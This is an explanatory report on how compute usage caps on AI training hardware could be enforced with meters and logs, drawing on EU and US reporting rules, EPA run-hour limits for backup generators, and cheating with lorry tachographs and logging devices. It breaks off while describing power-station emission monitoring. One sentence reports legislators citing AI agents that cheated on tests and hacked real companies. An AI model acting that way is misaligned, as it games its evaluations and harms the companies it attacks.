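# Enforcing Compute Usage Caps on AI Training Hardware with Meters and Logs

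## What a compute cap would limit, and who reports compute now

A compute cap, or usage cap, is a limit on how much computation an operator may carry out on AI hardware in a stated period. The nearest working model is the rule that limits how many hours a year an owner may run a backup generator. No government appears to have imposed such a cap on AI training hardware, but some require developers to report how much computation goes into their largest models. Proposals for a cap start from those reporting rules, which have established the unit of measurement and show how little a regulator can currently check.

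### Clusters, training runs and FLOP

AI training hardware here means accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic used in AI. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Developers install thousands of them in data centres and connect them with fast network links to form an accelerator cluster, which can work on a single job.

The largest jobs are training runs. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which are close to random before training. During a run, the cluster takes a piece of text, computes the model's prediction of what comes next (the forward pass), measures the error, and works backwards to find how to change each parameter to reduce the error (the backward pass). It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*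 (2025), which help companies apply the EU's AI Act, reserve the term "large pre-training run" for the main run that builds a model's general abilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning for special purposes may come after.

Both passes consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions of decimal numbers. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Training a language model of the usual design takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the guidelines' example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

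The Commission chose this measure because a single number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. FLOP also has an advantage over hours. A new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, so a count of hours means little until someone converts it to FLOP. At the speed the guidelines assume for Nvidia's H100 accelerator, one chip would need about 640 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, the figure that matters most in EU law, and ten thousand chips would need a little over three weeks.

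*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused abbreviations: FLOP, the number of operations in a training run, and FLOPS, the number of operations a chip or cluster can perform per second. A regulator needs a count of FLOP to know how much computation a cluster's owner has done, because the cluster's FLOPS rating measures only its capacity.

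### Reporting, owning and using

Three different kinds of rule can contain a number of this sort. A reporting threshold requires a developer to report to an authority once a model passes the number, but passing it is lawful. A limit on owning chips restricts who may buy or hold the hardware. A cap on use doesn't restrict ownership but limits how much the hardware may run, so a company with ten thousand accelerators might have to leave them idle for part of the year.

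The ownership limits now in force are mostly export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, defining the restricted chips by their performance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such controls depend on knowing where a chip goes after the sale and what its holder does with it, but provide no way to find out. The controls also don't limit how long a lawful buyer may run the chips.

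Even specialists do not always keep these rules distinct. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as an "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals often cite, but they say that crossing it brings closer scrutiny, which makes it a reporting threshold. Their own proposal, the Compute Pause Button, is much stricter and would prevent any training run above a set size. It would not cap a cluster's total use, because an operator could still carry out any number of smaller runs. Their list of possible rules also includes compute usage quotas, which come closest to the generator rule.

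A usage cap needs a meter, a log, and a consequence when the limit is reached. The meter counts the computing work. The log is a dated record of what ran, on which machines and for how long, which the verifier (a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body) can compare with the meter and with other evidence. The verifier needs both records, because without a meter the log contains only what the operator chose to write down, and without a log the verifier cannot tell whether the meter's total leaves out some machines.

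Without a consequence for exceeding it, a compute cap is only a reporting rule with better figures. The consequence can come before or after the breach. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the two with income tax, where an employer withholds part of each wage in advance and the tax office later collects arrears from people who underpaid. In computing, a chip that stops when its allowance runs out corresponds to withholding, and fining the data centre or seizing its chips corresponds to collecting arrears.

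Researchers disagree about how much of this already exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that "credible mechanisms already exist", but grant that several are not ready for use, especially those that require hardware changes. Ansari is more sceptical, and more convincing on this point because he rates each mechanism separately. He considers the chip-hour records that cloud companies already keep for billing usable now, although each company sees only its own customers and nobody sees the machines that developers run on their own premises. He says on-chip FLOP counters still need research and development. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also lists enforcing compute usage restrictions, verifying workloads and anti-tamper hardware as unsolved technical problems.

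### The law in October 2026

The EU has the most developed rule. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text of the AI Act as at 27 July 2026, still gives the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the total computation used to train a model exceeds that figure, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer may continue training but must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. The Commission can change the figure by secondary legislation, and may well need to, because Ansari estimates that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

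Compute is counted for each model over its whole life, not for each cluster or year. A developer could train ten separate models on the same machines at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and no model would reach the threshold even though their combined compute would be nine times that amount.

The developer also counts the compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring their usage. A notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. The developer may use any method that, in its own "best judgement", is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is reasonable for a forecast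 but wide for a limit. An honest developer could estimate 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that takes 1.2 × 10^25, stay within the margin, and see no reason to notify until its own monitoring showed the overshoot.

The rules on what to include widen the gap between the reported figure and what a meter would show. A developer that generates private synthetic data for training must count all the computation used to generate it, including for samples it discarded. It need not count safety evaluations, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models, or the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it then distils into a smaller one. These exclusions make some sense for a rule about the capabilities of one model, but a meter on the cluster would record counted and excluded work alike as chip activity. The reported and metered figures could therefore differ greatly even if no one lied,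 and a regulator who wanted to check one against the other would first need the developer's account of which work was counted and which was excluded.

The Commission may classify a model that its developer failed to report, if it learns that the model exists. It has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A fine may deter a company from hiding a model that it intends to sell in Europe, where rivals, customers and researchers will examine it. A fine does less to deter a company from reporting a false compute figure for a model just above the threshold, because the evidence is in the company's own records.

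The United States had a federal reporting rule for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters were also to disclose each cluster's location and computing power, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The threshold for clusters was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. The reports thus covered both capacity and use, as a verifier would want, but the order provided no independent check on either. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Ansari incorrectly names a different order. Executive Order 14409, of 2026, expands voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models" and, according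 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, stops short of licensing or advance clearance.

Two US state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, define a frontier model by the old federal threshold of 10^26 operations. Both require developers of these models to make disclosures and report incidents, but leave developers to determine whether they have crossed the threshold. State legislators now argue more forcefully for regulation than they did when they wrote these laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published in September, the lead sponsors of three state laws cited recent reports of AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies. The United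 Kingdom has no compute threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies.

Ansari finds that the EU, Britain, and the United States under the revoked order all rely on self-reported figures. None of the three has a technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. None of them caps use, either. In a survey from April 2026, Ansari finds FLOP caps only in proposals. The survey does not cover every country's law, so there may be an obscure exception, but no jurisdiction is known to limit how much an operator may run its accelerators.

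### Why pacing became a live question in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, when the blogger thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

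The letter's request is narrower than many headlines implied. As thezvi stresses, the signatories want the means to slow down later and do not call for a slowdown now. Some critics thought this too timid. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained of "softpedaling". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and others at MIRI, proposes that governments halt dangerous advances by treaty while people keep the use of today's systems. The letter names no particular tool and does not commit the signatories to a cap on compute, which is one of several candidates.

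A compute cap is a natural candidate because of the problem the signatories describe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company might accept a slower pace if all did, but none can risk slowing down alone. The US government's earlier interventions in 2026 do not solve this because they dealt with finished models, one company at a time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. A cap would limit training itself and could apply to every company at once. But companies and countries that hold back have to trust that their rivals are doing the same. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that international coordination would have to be "credible" and "verifiable".

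Self-reported figures are not reliable enough to enforce a cap. They have worked so far partly because developers gain little by understating them, since accurate reporting only means more paperwork. Under a cap, a developer that reports accurately could lose weeks of training while competitors pull ahead, so it has a stronger reason to understate. An operator can tamper with the meter so that it misses some of the work, or leave the meter alone and report falsely, by describing a training run as something else or keeping a whole cluster off the list.

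## Run-hour limits on backup generators

Owners of backup generators can have a reason to misreport how long they run them, much as an AI developer would under a compute cap, because extra hours can be worth money. At a data centre, the generator is usually a diesel engine that starts when the grid fails. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets owners install such engines with weaker pollution controls than engines in daily use need, if they seldom run outside an emergency. To enforce this, EPA limits non-emergency hours, requires a meter on many of the engines, and makes the owner keep a log.

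Data centres in Northern Virginia alone have 10,500 backup generators, according to CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026), a reprint of a press release from the Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group. Their combined capacity is nearly 27 gigawatts, an average of about 2.6 megawatts each.

### Why regulators count hours

The harm comes from the exhaust, which contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), soot and other pollutants. Measuring exhaust continuously takes instruments that need regular calibration, whereas a clock wired to the engine is cheap. If a regulator knows roughly how much an engine emits per unit of energy, the hours give an estimate of the rest:

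emissions = power × emission rate × hours

J. J. Keller's *Appendix I to Part 1039 Summary of Previous Emission Standards* (2023), a compliance publisher's reprint of the federal table, gives a "Tier 2" limit of 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour for diesel engines above 560 kilowatts. At that rate, a 3,000-kilowatt generator running at full power would emit 3,000 × 6.4 × 100 grams, or about 1.9 tonnes, in 100 hours, and about 168 tonnes in a full year of 8,760 hours. A 100-hour limit therefore cuts the engine's potential emissions by almost 99% without anyone having to measure the exhaust.

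The estimate is rough. The 6.4 grams cover NOx and non-methane hydrocarbons together, so NOx alone would be somewhat less. An engine idling through a test also emits far less than one at full power, although the meter records the same hour. The estimate could also be too low, because manufacturers had to meet the Tier 2 limit only in steady laboratory tests. The standard included no test under changing load and no limit that applied at every moment of operation. These errors matter little when choosing between 100 hours and 8,760, but they would matter a good deal to a regulator trying to tell 1.9 tonnes from 2.5.

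### The federal hour limits

Three subparts of the Code of Federal Regulations set the limits. Subpart ZZZZ of part 63 covers hazardous air pollutants from stationary engines and matters most for older ones. Subpart IIII of part 60 covers newer diesel engines, and subpart JJJJ covers spark-ignition engines, which mostly burn gas. All three define an emergency engine by how the owner uses it. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Reciprocating Internal Combustion Engines* (2022), which amended all three subparts, gives as examples a generator that powers critical equipment when the utility's supply fails and a pump that moves water in a fire or flood.

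Subpart ZZZZ, as it stands in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, sets no time limit on running a generator in an emergency. Non-emergency running is limited to 100 hours per calendar year. The owner may use those hours for maintenance checks and readiness tests if a government body, the manufacturer, the vendor, the grid operator or the insurer recommends the tests. An owner who needs more time can petition EPA, but doesn't have to if the owner has records showing that federal, state or local standards require longer testing.

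Up to 50 of the 100 hours may go to other non-emergency running. An owner who has already used 70 hours on tests has only 30 left for anything else. With one exception, the owner can't use the 50 hours to earn money from the grid. That rules out peak shaving (running the generator to avoid drawing power at expensive times) and non-emergency demand response (being paid to draw less from the grid, which a customer may do by running its own generator).

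As an exception, an owner may use the 50 hours to supply power under a financial arrangement if the local grid operator dispatches the engine to prevent a voltage collapse or line overload that could interrupt supply in the area. The operator must be following a recognised reliability protocol, and the power may go only to the site itself or the local network. The owner must record who gave the instruction and under which protocol. In subpart ZZZZ, this exception applies only at "area sources", sites whose hazardous emissions fall below the threshold for a "major source". Under subpart IIII, also in eCFR, it applies to newer diesel engines at both kinds of site.

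Because the count restarts each January, an owner could run a generator for 50 non-emergency hours at the end of December and another 50 at the start of January. Both years' totals would be legal, but the neighbours would breathe exhaust for 100 hours in just over four days.

If an owner breaks these conditions, the engine loses its emergency status and must meet every requirement for a non-emergency engine, which many engines cannot do without new equipment. Some new diesel engines meet the emergency standards but not the non-emergency ones. Above a small minimum size, manufacturers must permanently label these engines as being for stationary emergency use only. If an owner runs one of them too long, its label shows that it does not meet the standards that now apply to it.

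The penalty is also abrupt, because the text treats an owner who exceeds the limit by one hour the same as one who exceeds it by a thousand. This gives owners a strong reason to stay well below 100 hours, but it gives an owner who has reached hour 101 an equally strong reason to classify some of the earlier hours as emergency use.

### The meter, the log and the reports

Whether an engine must have a non-resettable hour meter depends on its age, size, site and emissions. J. J. Keller (2023) reprints the thresholds for spark-ignition engines, which are shown here alongside those from the other two subparts.

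| Emergency engine | Subpart | Meter required |
|---|---|---|
| Existing engine of any size at an area source, or of up to 500 horsepower at a major source | ZZZZ | Yes, if the engine has none |
| New or rebuilt four-stroke lean-burn gas engine, 250 to 500 horsepower, at a major source | ZZZZ | Yes, before first start |
| Newer diesel engine | IIII | Yes, before first start, unless it meets non-emergency standards |
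| Spark-ignition engine of 500 horsepower or more, built from July 2010 | JJJJ | Yes, unless it meets non-emergency standards |
| Spark-ignition engine of 130 to under 500 horsepower, built from January 2011 | JJJJ | Yes, unless it meets non-emergency standards |

The exemption for cleaner engines is sensible, since an engine that already meets the stricter standard gains nothing by being called an emergency engine. Other gaps are harder to defend. The meter rule in *40 CFR 63 Subpart ZZZZ* (2019) omits existing emergency engines above 500 horsepower at major sources. The subpart also fully exempts some existing emergency engines, including residential ones at area sources. These engines must stay within the hour limits to qualify for the exemption, but the subpart doesn't require them to meter or log those hours.

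The rules require an hour meter that cannot be reset, but the monitoring provisions of subpart ZZZZ set no accuracy test, seal or inspection schedule for it. By contrast, the same provisions require owners to audit continuous emission monitors for accuracy every year, and those monitors must complete a measurement at least every 15 minutes. If an hour meter stops, or a mechanic replaces it with a new one reading zero, only other records can fill the gap. Maintenance records, which owners of existing emergency engines must keep, can give a rough cross-check, and so can fuel deliveries. Subpart ZZZZ requires daily fuel metering for some engines that burn landfill or digester gas, but not for ordinary emergency diesels.

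The owner keeps a log alongside the meter. Subpart ZZZZ requires the log to show the hours the meter recorded, how many were for emergencies, what made each an emergency, and how many were for other purposes. It also requires owners to keep each record for five years in a form that an inspector can review quickly. Subpart IIII requires the log to show the time of operation and the reason for it.

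Most of this information stays at the site. Owners of emergency diesels under subpart IIII don't have to submit an initial notification, and owners of existing emergency engines under subpart ZZZZ are also exempt from the usual notices. Owners must file an annual report on hours only for engines above 100 horsepower that ran under the exception for local power failures. The report gives the engine's coordinates, the date and the start and end time of each such run, who dispatched the engine, and why. Owners file it electronically by 31 March, and EPA publishes what they file under subpart IIII. If an engine runs only for tests and for what its owner calls emergencies, these provisions require no annual hours report, though a state permit may. Regulators see that engine's log when an inspector visits or asks for it.

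The reporting duty therefore applies to the hours that are easiest to verify. When a grid operator dispatches an engine, the grid operator as well as the owner knows when it ran. Ordinary emergency hours have no limit, and for those only the owner may know when the engine ran.

### What the meter cannot show

Suppose an engine's meter advances by H hours in a year. If E is the time spent on emergencies, T on testing and maintenance, and N on other permitted running, then

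H = E + T + N, with T + N ≤ 100 and N ≤ 50.

The meter measures only total hours, H. The limits apply to T and N, which the inspector learns from the owner's log, and E has no limit. If the meter shows 190 hours and the log accurately lists 120 emergency hours and 70 hours of tests, the owner has complied. If 40 of those emergency hours were really tests, T is actually 110 and the owner has broken the rule. The meter shows 190 in both cases. Even a perfect meter would not reveal the violation, because it records only how long the generator ran, and the false entries misstate why it ran.

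An inspector has to look for evidence of the emergency elsewhere. If the owner says the power failed from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m., the utility should have a record of the outage. A claimed emergency that had no matching outage, or lasted much longer than the outage, would need an explanation. This check is fairly reliable because the utility keeps its records for its own purposes and has no stake in a customer's generator log.

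The outside check on emergency claims weakens as data centres produce more of their own electricity. The federal definition of an emergency also covers the failure of a site's "normal power source" where the site generates its own power. The owner then controls the generator that supposedly failed, the records of the failure, and the backup engine and its log. An inspector could still compare fuel use or look for repair invoices, but no outside utility could confirm the failure.

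The regulations also give no figures for how often owners make false entries, and a lack of visible breaches would prove little because the logs mostly stay on site. The rules show that a government can impose a run-hour cap on thousands of machines with simple equipment, but they are much weaker evidence that the logs are true.

### Permit limits and the 500-hour default

Air permits add a second set of hour limits. State and local agencies issue most air permits for data centres. The agencies start from a site's "potential to emit", the most pollution it could release in a year. A site with a low enough potential counts as a minor source, so its developer avoids the more demanding review for major sources.

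The cautious assumption for an ordinary engine is that it runs all year, or 8,760 hours. In September 1995 guidance, EPA advised against assuming this for emergency generators, since nobody expects a backup engine to run that long. The agency recommended adding the hours grid power might be unavailable to the hours needed for maintenance, and offered 500 hours as a worst-case default. A permitting authority may use another number if, for example, local outage records support it.

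The number of operating hours the agency assumes has a large effect on the permit. In 500 hours, the 3,000-kilowatt engine emits 9.6 tonnes at the Tier 2 rate. A site with forty such engines could emit 384 tonnes, compared with about 6,700 tonnes if the agency assumes they run continuously. A developer may ask for an hour limit in its permit because a binding limit can reduce the site's potential emissions enough to make it a minor source. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page for developers, lists 1989 guidance on permit conditions that legally limit potential emissions.

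The 500-hour default is a number for estimating emissions. It doesn't entitle an owner to run a generator for 500 hours, and it binds the owner only when a permit makes it a condition. Arkansas Division of Environmental Quality's *Response to Comments* describes a draft permit for a company called Lycus that based the annual emission limits for two emergency generators on 500 hours, while another condition held them to 100 total hours per calendar year. Lycus pointed out the mismatch in December 2020. Read literally, the condition would have put the company in breach during a five-day power cut, when federal law allows unlimited running.

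Virginia, which has so many of these engines, deliberately limits their total hours. EPA's rule allows unlimited hours in emergencies, whereas Virginia allows 500 hours for all purposes combined, according to a comparison dated 17 January 2025 by the state's Department of Environmental Quality (Virginia DEQ, 2025). The department describes its definition of an emergency as narrower than the federal one in many respects. The state definition is also federally enforceable because it is part of Virginia's plan for implementing the Clean Air Act.

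A limit on total hours is much easier to check than the federal one. In the notation above, it requires only that H ≤ 500, so an inspector can detect a breach from two meter readings without deciding whether any particular run was an emergency. The owner can still tamper with the meter, but no longer gains hours by inventing an emergency. However, the limit is less flexible. A three-week outage would use up the whole allowance, and a hospital or data centre would then have to choose between breaking its permit and losing power.

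Neither kind of limit stops total pollution from growing as companies buy more engines, unless a permit also caps the whole site. Amazon's minor-source permits allow its backup generators in Northern Virginia to emit 4,200 tons of NOx, according to Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026). At the Tier 2 rate, about 400 engines of 3,000 kilowatts would emit that much if each ran for 500 hours. The figure comes from opponents of the industry, and actual emissions may be far below the permitted amount, but it gives an idea of how much pollution many "minor" permits can allow in total.

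Outsiders may soon find it harder to learn what these permits allow. On 7 July 2026 EPA proposed to let states decide whether to give public notice and a 30-day comment period before they issue certain minor-source permits. Federal law now requires both. *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reports that the proposal had drawn more than 4,200 comments when the comment period closed in August and was still not final on 6 October. An EPA spokesperson quoted in Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data* said that the plan would not change federal emission standards and would let states take the lead. Mike Koerber, a former deputy director of EPA's air quality office, objected that residents of some states would be "kept completely in the dark". The proposal would not change the hour limits, but neighbours who never hear of a permit can't object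 to the limit it sets and would find it hard to tell when an engine exceeds it.

### Which hours count as an emergency

EPA and its critics have argued more about which uses the 100 hours should cover than about the number itself. The longest dispute was over emergency demand response, in which a grid operator short of power calls on customers to run their own generators. In January 2013 EPA amended the rules to allow this within the 100 hours. EPA's *Specifics about Provisions Related to Emergency Reciprocating Internal Combustion Engines*, a fact sheet from the time, presents it as a way to prevent blackouts. Owners could run their engines when the grid operator declared a Level 2 energy emergency alert, or when voltage or frequency fell at least 5% below standard.

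Delaware and industry and environmental groups challenged the change, and in 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down both provisions. According to EPA's 2022 notice, the court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily and capriciously in allowing up to 100 hours a year for emergency demand response. The court delayed the ruling's effect until May 2016 so that owners could prepare. After that date, an engine running for these purposes had to stop or meet the non-emergency standards.

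EPA didn't remove the void provisions from the code until August 2022. For more than six years, an owner who relied on the printed regulation alone could have had an accurate meter reading and still logged demand-response hours as lawful when they were not.

The narrower exception for local power failures survived, and became more important as data centres strained the grid. On 1 May 2025 EPA (2025) explained how data centres and power companies could use it, in a release that mentioned maintaining "America's lead on artificial intelligence". EPA confirmed that certain engines may supply power for up to 50 hours a year in non-emergency conditions. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis calls this the "50-Hour Rule" in *New EPA Guidance Clarifies When Data Centers and Other Operators May Utilize* (2025). The regulations already allowed these hours, so the guidance mainly told owners that EPA was content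 for them to use the allowance. Another law firm, Sidley, notes in *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025) that the guidance is nonbinding but reads it as a sign of flexibility. EPA said it was also evaluating "more substantive changes".

Emergency orders from the Department of Energy created a larger exception in 2026. The department issued them under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act during hot weather in spring and summer. Some required data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before the grid operator declared a Level 3 alert. EPA says on its page for data centres that it treats running under these orders as emergency operation, so those hours have no limit and don't count towards the 50-hour limit.

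This is hard to reconcile with the court's decision. The 2013 provision covered generators that ran under a Level 2 alert, and the 2026 orders cover generators that run just before a Level 3 alert, when grid conditions may be much the same. EPA can answer that a federal order under a separate statute differs from a standing exemption for demand response, and that difference may well be legally sufficient. Even so, the court refused to allow this activity for 100 hours a year, and an order can now allow it without any hour limit for as long as the emergency lasts.

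The rules treat a generator's run differently depending on the reason for it. Running it to avoid high electricity prices is forbidden. If the local grid operator dispatches it to relieve an overloaded line, and the other conditions hold, the run counts towards the 50 hours. If the Department of Energy orders the run, it doesn't count towards any limit. The exhaust and the meter reading are the same in all three cases. Dispatch instructions and federal orders loosen the cap, but they also make the log entries for those runs more reliable, because both come from someone other than the owner and an inspector can verify them.

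### Temporary turbines

The 100-hour limit doesn't apply to gas turbines, because they are not reciprocating engines, and companies waiting for a grid connection have used them as a main power supply. The best-known dispute concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which began running turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 without air permits. County health officials said temporary turbines needed no permit if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. Environmental groups, led by the Southern Environmental Law Center, argued that the exemption did not cover these turbines and that xAI had needed permits from the start. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

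The 364-day limit restricts how long a machine stays at a site, not how much it runs, so a turbine could burn gas day and night for the whole period and still comply. To enforce the limit, a verifier has to know which unit stood at which site on which dates, and an hour meter does not record that. If the limit applies to each individual machine, an owner could replace each turbine with an identical one before day 364 and restart the count, while the site's emissions continued unchanged. A rule that counts the time during which any turbine does the same job at the site would prevent this. Inspectors would then need serial numbers and dated site visits to find out whether a "new" installation continued the old one.

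EPA has since created a federal category for temporary turbines. Its new standards took effect on 16 March 2026, according to the agency's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers and Air Quality* says that small and medium turbines can qualify for up to 24 months at a single location, and that their owners comply mainly by keeping the manufacturer's certification on file. Twenty-four months is about 17,500 hours, 175 times the annual non-emergency allowance for a backup diesel. The Department of Justice has intervened in continuing litigation over turbine use, according to National Law Review.

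A further change could remove some generators from the stationary rules altogether. In March 2026 EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, confirmed that the agency was considering whether to treat large on-site generators at data centres as mobile sources (Collins and Boudreau, 2026, *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet*). The idea covers diesel generators as well as turbines. The law firm Frantz Ward, in *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”*, expects that developers could then avoid the permits that major stationary sources need, at least for portable or truck-mounted units. The federal run-hour limits apply to stationary engines, so they would presumably no longer apply to a diesel generator that EPA reclassified as mobile.

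## What tachographs, emission monitors and audits show about cheating

Generator logs mostly stay on site, so they provide little evidence of how often owners falsify them. Regulators have learned more about cheating in other industries, where someone measured the same activity a second time or a participant confessed. Haulage companies, power stations, factories and a car maker have all had reason to make a meter or report show less than the true figure.

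### Lorry drivers' hours

The EU and the US limit how long a lorry driver may spend at the wheel, because tired drivers cause crashes. The basic daily limit is nine hours in the EU, or ten on two days a week, and eleven hours in the US. The driver operates the meter that records these hours, and the haulier keeps the records. Both can earn more from longer days, so both may want the meter to read low.

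In the EU the meter is a tachograph. A motion sensor, usually on the gearbox, sends a signal to a recording unit in the cab, which stores when the lorry moved and who was driving. The driver must insert a personal chip card before setting off. According to the European Commission's *Tachograph* page, the card holds at least 56 days of the driver's activity, so an inspector can compare it with the recording unit's memory. Under the current law on EUR-Lex (2024), a card also identifies its holder's role. For example, a workshop's card unlocks the calibration settings, but a driver's card doesn't.

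Before a manufacturer can sell a tachograph in the EU, an authority in a member state must certify that the device meets the legal requirements, a step called type-approval. Approved workshops then install, calibrate and seal it. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) defines a periodic inspection, in which a workshop checks that the tachograph works, that its settings match the vehicle, and that nobody has attached a manipulation device. The tachograph uses its settings to convert sensor pulses into distance and speed, so a wrong conversion factor would distort the record of every journey.

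The tachograph also records irregularities in its own operation. The regulation calls an irregularity an "event" if it may result from attempted fraud and a "fault" if it may result from a malfunction. These categories don't establish the cause, since a sensor signal could be lost because a cable came loose or because the driver pulled it out.

These precautions left several ways to cheat. In the impact assessment that preceded the 2014 regulation, the European Commission (2011) listed seals that did not reliably show tampering, weaknesses in the encryption, misuse of driver cards, and fraudulent or negligent workshops. Better electronics would help with only some of these. A driver who borrows a colleague's card produces an authentic record under the wrong name, and a dishonest workshop can put a genuine seal on a tachograph that it has set wrongly. The assessment also found that member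 states trained their enforcement officers differently, so the same trick might work in one country and fail in another.

The EU responded with "smart" tachographs, which also record the lorry's satellite position and can send data by radio to inspectors at the roadside. Inspectors now have to know two versions of the device, and the European Commission's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023) covers the new features. The position record is useful because it doesn't depend on the motion sensor. If the tachograph shows a lorry at rest while its satellite position changes by 200 kilometres, the inspector knows that one record is wrong.

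The United States instead relied for years on manufacturers to certify their own electronic logging devices (ELDs). Most commercial drivers there must use an ELD, which takes driving time from the vehicle's engine. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) keeps a register of the devices, but a safety consultant quoted in Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) said the providers "put themselves on the list initially".

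Some vendors seem to have used cheating as a selling point. The trade magazine CCJ reports in *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting after logs-tampering craze* that vendors were cold-calling carriers with offers to help them break the hours rules. According to Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry*, drivers at Extra Mile International, a fleet of 200 lorries, alleged in sworn declarations that their ELD came with an on-demand editing service that routinely gave them extra hours. The article adds that inspectors find this kind of fabrication hard to detect.

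FMCSA removed 25 devices in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. Bulk Transporter counted 62 additions that year to the list of revoked devices, which by then had hundreds of entries. The two may have counted different things. When FMCSA revoked fourteen more devices on 4 March 2026, CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks 14 ELDs off list off approved devices* (2026) listed the Android and iOS versions of one product separately. These figures count products that failed to meet federal requirements, perhaps because of bad design, and they rise when the agency checks more closely, so they don't measure the rate of cheating.

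On 1 December 2025 FMCSA announced stricter vetting of devices. It plans to verify each applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and to compare new applications with its lists of active, inactive and revoked products. This addresses a weakness that had let providers re-register revoked devices. Two of the twelve devices in the batch that Overdrive describes shared an address and owners with Phoenix ELD, the provider that court documents linked to the alleged scheme at Extra Mile.

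The new process still doesn't require an independent laboratory to test the device (Lockridge 2025, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System*). Canada does require third-party certification (Wiseman 2025, *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*). FMCSA gave no timetable for its changes, and FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers' ELDs* mentions a further rule proposal for November 2026. Even a laboratory test would not stop a vendor from later editing logs for a customer who asked.

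FMCSA is also rather lenient after it revokes a device. When it revoked four on 30 December 2025, it told their users to go back to paper logs or logging software and gave them until 1 March to buy a replacement, according to CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks four ELDs off list of approved devices*. For those two months, a carrier that had bought an unreliable meter could keep paper records, which are even easier to falsify.

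### Making a silent meter expensive

American power stations face a much harsher rule when a meter fails. The Acid Rain Program caps their total sulphur dioxide (SO2) emissions by issuing a limited number of allowances, each covering one ton. A plant must hand in enough allowances to cover its emissions and can sell any left over, so every ton missing from its records is worth money.

Most plants measure their emissions with a continuous emission monitoring system, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). The system measures a pollutant's concentration in the stack and the gas flow, which together give the mass emitted each hour. EPA issued the monitoring rules (40 CFR Part 75) in January 1993, and other emissions trading programmes have since adopted them.

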